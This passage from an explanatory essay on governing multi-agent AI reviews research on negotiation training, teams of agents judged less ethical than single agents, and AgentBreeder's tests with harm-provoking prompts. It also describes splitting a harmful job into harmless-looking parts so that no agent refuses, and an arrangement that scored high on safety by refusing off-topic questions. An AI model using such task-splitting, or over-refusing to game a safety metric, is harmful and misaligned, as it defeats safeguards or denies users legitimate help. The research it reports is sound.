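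These models are now dated, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once. But anyone who builds a panel to make ethical decisions should at least collect the first verdicts separately, because if the agents speak in turn, their agreement may come from copying the first speaker.

### Training models to negotiate towards a shared value

Developers can train models to discuss well. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-14B to resolve moral disagreements in a way that promotes a value they call Collective Agency. It combines knowledge, benevolence, power (the capacity to carry out one's intentions) and vitality (the capacity to adapt and grow).

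Another language model wrote 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing roles, such as one that minimises cost and one that maximises quality. For each dilemma, the training worked like this:

1. The model and a frozen copy of itself take opposing roles and negotiate for up to seven turns.
2. GPT-4o-mini decides after each turn whether they have agreed on a concrete plan.
3. If they agree, the model writes up the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5 for Collective Agency. If they don't agree, the score is 0.
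4. The process runs eight times per dilemma. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the dialogues that scored above the average of the eight.

GPT-5.2 judged the results by comparing pairs of answers in both orders. A win counted only if GPT-5.2 preferred the same answer both times, and the researchers excluded inconsistent verdicts. These are the win rates on 100 new dilemmas when the models sampled their answers with some randomness:

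| Comparison | Better at Collective Agency | Better at resolving the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by negotiation vs. original model | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| Trained alone on the same value vs. original model | 58.0% | 41.8% |
| Trained by negotiation vs. trained alone | 51.4% | 72.8% |

Training a model alone on the value of Collective Agency seems to have made it worse at settling disagreements, while training by negotiation made it better. But on open-ended questions with no conflict, the model trained alone did better on that value, winning about 60% of the comparisons.

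No people judged these answers, and one published example suggests that GPT-5.2's verdicts deserve some doubt. In it, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. The model trained by negotiation advises the therapist to guide the client towards confessing voluntarily, and claims that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". But the client may refuse, and the therapist must then choose between confidentiality and the innocent prisoner, which is the dilemma the model was supposed to address. GPT-5.2 called this answer realistic, but criticised the original model's answer for promising to ensure exoneration.

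The training may encourage answers like this. A failed negotiation always scores 0, so training favors agreeing on something even if the two positions can't be reconciled. During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. The researchers, not the agents, also chose the value, Collective Agency, before training began.

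### Whether safe agents make a safe team

A team can be less ethical than its members even if nobody has tampered with them. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks for a simulated consultancy and a software company. The teams' solutions did better on business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical. In a task about detecting sepsis in intensive care, for example, single agents tended to put more weight on not missing cases than teams did.

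Single agents refused unethical requests more often than teams did, but that explained only part of the gap. In the teams, one agent made a proposal and others with different specialisms improved it, so no agent may have been responsible for objecting to the project as a whole. The study compares teams with single agents, so it doesn't show what effect a governor would have had. The researchers' blog post has the more cautious title *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*.

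The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes two ways that safe agents can form an unsafe group. A property that every member has may not hold for the group, or the members together may be able to do something dangerous that none of them can do alone. For example, an attacker can split a harmful job into parts that each look harmless, so that no part gives an agent a reason to refuse.

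But the way a team is organised can also make it safer. Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, tested seven ways of organising calls to GPT-4o mini, using prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A language model judged the answers with yes/no questions based on the principles Anthropic had published for Claude. The researchers ran two tests, one that scored safe answers and one that scored unsafe ones:

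| Arrangement | Safe answers, first test | Unsafe answers, second test |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reasoning step by step | 29.2% | 76.8% |
| Vote among several answers | 22.8% | 70.8% |
| Self-refinement | 26.0% | 71.6% |
| Several deliberately different attempts | 25.8% | 73.6% |
| Debate | 36.4% | 56.0% |
| Stating general principles first | 40.8% | 58.0% |
| Assigning an expert role | 18.0% | 46.4% |

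Self-refinement made no clear difference, given margins of error of about 5 or 6 points. Debate gave safer answers than the single agent in both tests, but the difference was clear only in the second. Assigning an expert role looks like the least safe arrangement in the first test and the safest in the second. Its two figures add up to only 64%, so the explanation may be that many of its runs failed and scored zero in both tests.

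Rosser and Foerster then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet invent new arrangements of agents over many generations, keeping the best. When they selected for safety as well as ability on a reading task, one arrangement gave 86.0% safe answers and was almost as helpful as the single agent. When they selected for harmful answers, the worst arrangement was unsafe 81.6% of the time. They suggest that combining agents may be more likely to weaken a model's safety than to strengthen it. But selecting for safety improved on the single agent by a very large margin, while selecting for harm barely worsened it. The single agent was already unsafe 76.8% of the time, which left little room to make it worse.

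An arrangement could also meet the safety standard without behaving well. The one with the highest safety score in the search, 95.2%, often refused questions outside its subject. It scored 49.6% on a separate test of helpfulness, compared with 86.8% for the single agent. A governor that counted only unsafe answers would have picked it.

### Whose standard a governor should hold

If agents can satisfy a standard without acting well, it matters who writes the standard and who can change it. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that no single framework of values is generally accepted, partly because cultures and uses differ. They distinguish top-down approaches, which start from written principles, from bottom-up ones, which learn values from people's behaviour. A governor could use a fixed written standard, let the parties negotiate one,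 or apply several standards separately.

A great advantage of a *fixed written standard* is that people can read it before the system acts. They can object to a rule, test whether the governor follows it and hold its author responsible. The rule also stays the same regardless of which agent speaks first or whether the agents persuade one another to accept more harm. Zeng and colleagues prefer the top-down approach for similar reasons, and warn that values learned from behaviour can reproduce biases in the data.

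The main objection to a written rule is that its writers can't foresee every case and may have written it for their own benefit. The airline's ban on changing basic economy tickets protects its revenue and makes no exception for funerals. The airline could add one, but other customers will have equally good reasons that nobody thought of. Agents may also ignore a written rule, as the firms in the simulated market often did, but that enforcement problem could arise with any standard.

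A *negotiated standard* can draw on what the people or agents concerned know about their own situation. Passengers, for example, know which delays hurt them most, and crews know which promises they can't keep. The parties can also revise the standard when it fails. In the fishing simulation, groups that voted on a rule each round generally survived longer than groups without a rule.

A procedure that is fair to the negotiating parties can be unfair to everyone else, such as passengers when airlines agree on fares. Including those affected helps only if they have enough power to refuse a bad deal. Language models that negotiate on people's behalf also risk agreeing because of the order in which they speak or because their training rewarded agreement.

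*Keeping several standards apart* leaves disagreements between people visible. A hospital's governor could assess a treatment plan by its expected benefit, the patient's rights and fairness to other patients, and report each result separately. If the plan meets all three standards, the hospital can go ahead with more confidence. If the results conflict, a doctor or ethics committee can see which standards are in tension, which a single score such as the Ethical Cooperation Score would hide.

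But some decisions allow only one answer. One of the training dilemmas in *Learning to Negotiate* has a single ventilator and two critical patients, a young parent and an elderly scientist whose research could save thousands. Separate reports under each standard don't settle who gets the ventilator. The hospital needs either a person who decides or a rule for ranking the standards, which is itself a standard that people will dispute. Requiring the choice to satisfy every standard doesn't help, because if the standards conflict, neither patient gets the ventilator.

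The three approaches can be combined. Zeng and colleagues describe values in nested levels, where universal principles limit national and industry values, which in turn limit an organisation's own. An airline alliance could similarly set a fixed ban on agreements that harm passengers, negotiate everything else, and have humans decide when principles conflict. This would protect passengers better than negotiation alone and leave more room for local knowledge than a single rulebook. Someone would still have to write the fixed part, and the parties will disagree about how much it should cover.
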